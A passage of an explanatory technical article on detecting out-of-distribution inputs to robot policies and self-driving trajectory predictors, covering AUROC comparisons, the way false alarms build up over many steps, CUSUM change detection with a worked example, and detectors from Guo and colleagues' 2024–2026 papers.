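| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Instruction for objects that are not there | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average over all 17 changes | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

For changes made while the robot was moving, the averages were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76. Some changes were hard to detect with any of the scores. For example, when the researchers shifted a camera by 2 cm and 3° during a task, no AUROC in this comparison exceeded 0.58.

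The instruction for objects absent from the scene is another kind of OOD input, an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs. The robot was given the same instruction in another task and has encountered the scene before. Detectors that used only one raw input therefore scored 0.50, while the scores in the table, which combine the inputs, were nearly perfect.

For the wrong gripper position, by contrast, a detector that used only the raw position readings had an AUROC of 1.00, while a score for the whole policy missed the error or detected it only weakly. Running several detectors on one policy takes little compute, and their scores also indicate which input is unusual.

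Unfamiliar inputs did not always make the robot fail. Changes that were detected more strongly usually reduced its success rate more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. But mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without any observed drop in success. Among the changes that the action features detected almost perfectly, the drop ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure.

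The researchers also tried handing the most uncertain situations to a second policy, the supervisor. This helped most where the supervisor could solve the problem. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none. But the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of change, so the test does not show how well it would handle other changes.

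On unaltered versions of the tasks, the scores predicted poorly which attempts would fail. The AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.61 with the action features and 0.55 with two policies. Part of the reason is chance, since 44% of the variation in success arose between repeated attempts from the same starting situation. No score could predict that part before an attempt begins.

The single-policy scores were also much faster to compute. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the input features, 8.9 minutes with the action features and 38.8 minutes with two policies. The evidence is limited to one policy in simulation.

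### A small false-alarm rate at every step

These AUROC values compare individual observations, so they don't show how often a detector would interrupt a normal run. If a threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal steps, and the steps are independent, then 99.4% of normal 100-step runs will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). OOD inputs are also rare, which makes most alarms false even for single inputs.

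| False alarms per step | Runs of 100 steps with a false alarm | Runs of 1,000 steps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost all |
| 1% | 63% | Almost all |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Sedlmeier and colleagues set their threshold at one standard deviation above the average score. If the scores followed a Gaussian, this threshold would flag about 16% of normal steps. If the steps were also independent, 82% of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm within ten steps.

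In practice, scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar because the situation changes slowly. If each run of 100 steps consisted of ten blocks, each with a constant score, there would be only ten independent chances of a false alarm, and 40% of normal runs would contain at least one. If the score never changed during a run, only 5% would.

Correlation makes false alarms come in longer bursts, but the average stays at five flagged steps per 100. This weakens a common remedy, which is to wait until several steps in a row exceed the threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance that three particular steps in a row are all false alarms is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the score is the same at all three steps, the chance is still 5%, so waiting does not reduce false alarms.

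A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose scores are independent and Gaussian, and a change raises their average by one standard deviation. A threshold that gives one false alarm per 2,000 normal steps would flag about 1.1% of the steps after the change, so the first alarm would come about 90 steps after the change on average.

### Adding up weak evidence

Those 90 steps contain plenty of evidence, but a threshold on single steps discards every score below it. Sequential change detection adds up the evidence across steps. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians developed for industrial quality control. The description here follows *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024).

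Let *f* be the probability density of an error in normal operation and *g* its density after a change. When a new error *e*ₜ arrives, CUSUM updates a running sum:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln [g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)]).

The logarithm is positive if the error is more likely after a change than before it, and negative otherwise. The detector resets negative sums to zero because a sum that fell far below zero during a long period without changes would delay a later alarm. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *b*.

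As an example, suppose errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the average rises from 1 to 2 metres. The logarithm then simplifies to *e*ₜ − 1.5. With a threshold of 3 and a change just before step 5, the calculation might go as follows:

| Step | Error (m) | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
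| 4 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.6 | +1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.2 | +0.7 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fourth error after the change. A single-step threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would be 2.64 metres, too high to detect any of these four errors.

A threshold of 3 is too low for real use, since it guarantees an average of only about 20 steps between false alarms. In general, a threshold of *b* guarantees an average of at least *e*^*b* steps. For long intervals, the delay is approximately

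ln(average time between false alarms) / KL(g ‖ f),

where the KL divergence is the average evidence per step after the change, here 0.5. For 2,000 steps between false alarms, the threshold is 7.6 and the delay is about 15 steps, compared with 90 for the single-step threshold. Because of the logarithm, extending the interval to 200,000 steps adds only about nine steps to the delay.

Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case. The proof assumes that the errors are independent, that *f* stays the same until the change, and that both densities are known.

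Driving can violate all of these conditions. If ten steps at a busy junction have an average error of 2 metres, the sum in the example rises by about 5, even if such junctions were common in training. The density after a change is also hard to know in advance, because snow may affect the errors differently from a fallen load.

Guo and colleagues deal with the unknown density by assuming that the errors shift upward by at least κ and designing the test for a shift of exactly κ. κ should be set low, because a test designed for too large a shift can miss a smaller one. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, a true shift of η adds an average of κ(η − κ/2) to the sum at each step. If the true shift is 2.5, designing for 1 gives an average of +2. Designing for 5 gives 0, and designing for 10 gives −25, so the sum keeps returning to zero and the test almost never detects the shift.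 In their demonstration with a true shift of 2.5, the test designed for 1 detected the change, and those designed for 5 and 10 failed.

### Predicting what other vehicles will do

A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will be in the next few seconds and plans around them. Guo and colleagues applied CUSUM to the errors of these predictions, using recorded traffic from three datasets. To create a change at a known time, they slightly altered a vehicle's recorded path in a way that was physically plausible but designed to mislead the predictor. These alterations raised the average error by 149%.

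On one dataset, with every method set to the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM took 3 steps to detect the change when given accurate densities for the errors before and after it. It took 5 steps when given the density before the change but only the mean and variance after it, and 8 when given only the mean and variance for both periods. A rule that compares each error with a moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50.

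*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) addresses the busy-junction problem. Guo and Su found that normal errors fall into a low group and a high group, with 6% to 42% in the high group depending on the predictor and the dataset. Their detector estimates which group the current error belongs to, compares the error with that group's density, and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each group.

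In simulations where the errors tended to stay in one group for a while, this reduced the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the errors never switched groups, it made almost no difference (12.3 versus 11.8 steps). The detector also worked with limited knowledge of the change. The delay was 8.2 steps with the full density, 9.1 with only its mean and variance, and 12.4 with an assumed minimum shift, while the false-alarm rate stayed between 3.4% and 3.6%.

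In March 2026, Guo and Su dropped the assumption that successive errors are independent in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. They described normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches between low and high error with fixed probabilities. On highways, the probability of a switch was 15% to 32% per step, so a high error was likely to be followed by another. In crowded city scenes, it was close to 90%, so high and low errors tended to alternate.

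The new detector therefore uses pairs of consecutive errors, which also reveal a change in how often the errors switch. It collects blocks of 50 errors and measures how far the pairs in each block differ from normal pairs. It subtracts a small allowance from this distance and adds the result to a running sum, as CUSUM does. It does not require the probability density of the errors after the change.

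| Detector | Highway | Mixed city traffic | Dense city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score for single errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| CUSUM with one normal density (2024) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| CUSUM with two error groups (2025) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of errors (2026) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

These AUROC values support accumulating evidence over time and modelling how errors follow one another. The delays are harder to interpret. In one test the new detector took 17.5 steps to raise an alarm and the 2025 version took 26.9, but a detector that checks its sum only after every 50 errors could not normally react that fast. The paper also mentions a sliding window, which may explain the discrepancy.

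The three studies compared CUSUM with ensembles and dropout only on computing time, not on detection, so an ensemble might detect some changes earlier or more reliably. In the 2025 study, CUSUM with two error groups took 5.1 milliseconds per step, including the prediction, while dropout took 29.4 and an ensemble 38.7.

The altered paths also favour detectors based on prediction errors, because the researchers chose alterations that make those errors grow. Such detectors would not raise an alarm on a new kind of road if predictions stayed accurate there.

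### Errors become known late

The average error of a forecast can be calculated only after the last predicted position has been observed. In the 2024 experiments, each forecast covered 6, 12 or 25 future positions, depending on the dataset. The reported delay of 3 steps is a count of errors and leaves out this wait, so with forecasts of six positions the real delay would be about nine steps. A detector could use only the first predicted position, but the errors there are usually smaller and may reveal less.

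Uncertainty scores are available before an agent acts. Keller and colleagues' score can make a robot ask for help before its first movement. Prashant and colleagues' detector needs the result of an action, so it can raise an alarm only after one step, which may be too late for a robot about to grasp a glass.

However, a fast uncertainty score can't raise an alarm if it stays low. Value uncertainty fell when the physics changed in the Ant test, and the simulators that drifted back to familiar codes showed little disagreement while their errors grew. Tracking errors would eventually reveal both problems, so a system with enough computing power has reason to monitor errors as well as uncertainty.

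CUSUM can accumulate uncertainty scores instead of errors. This would require a model of how those scores vary in normal operation, including the correlation between neighbouring steps. A constant scale factor would cancel in the ratio of the densities if the normal scores had the same factor. But a factor that grows with the horizon, like the one in Singh's simulator, would make the sum rise in normal runs too.
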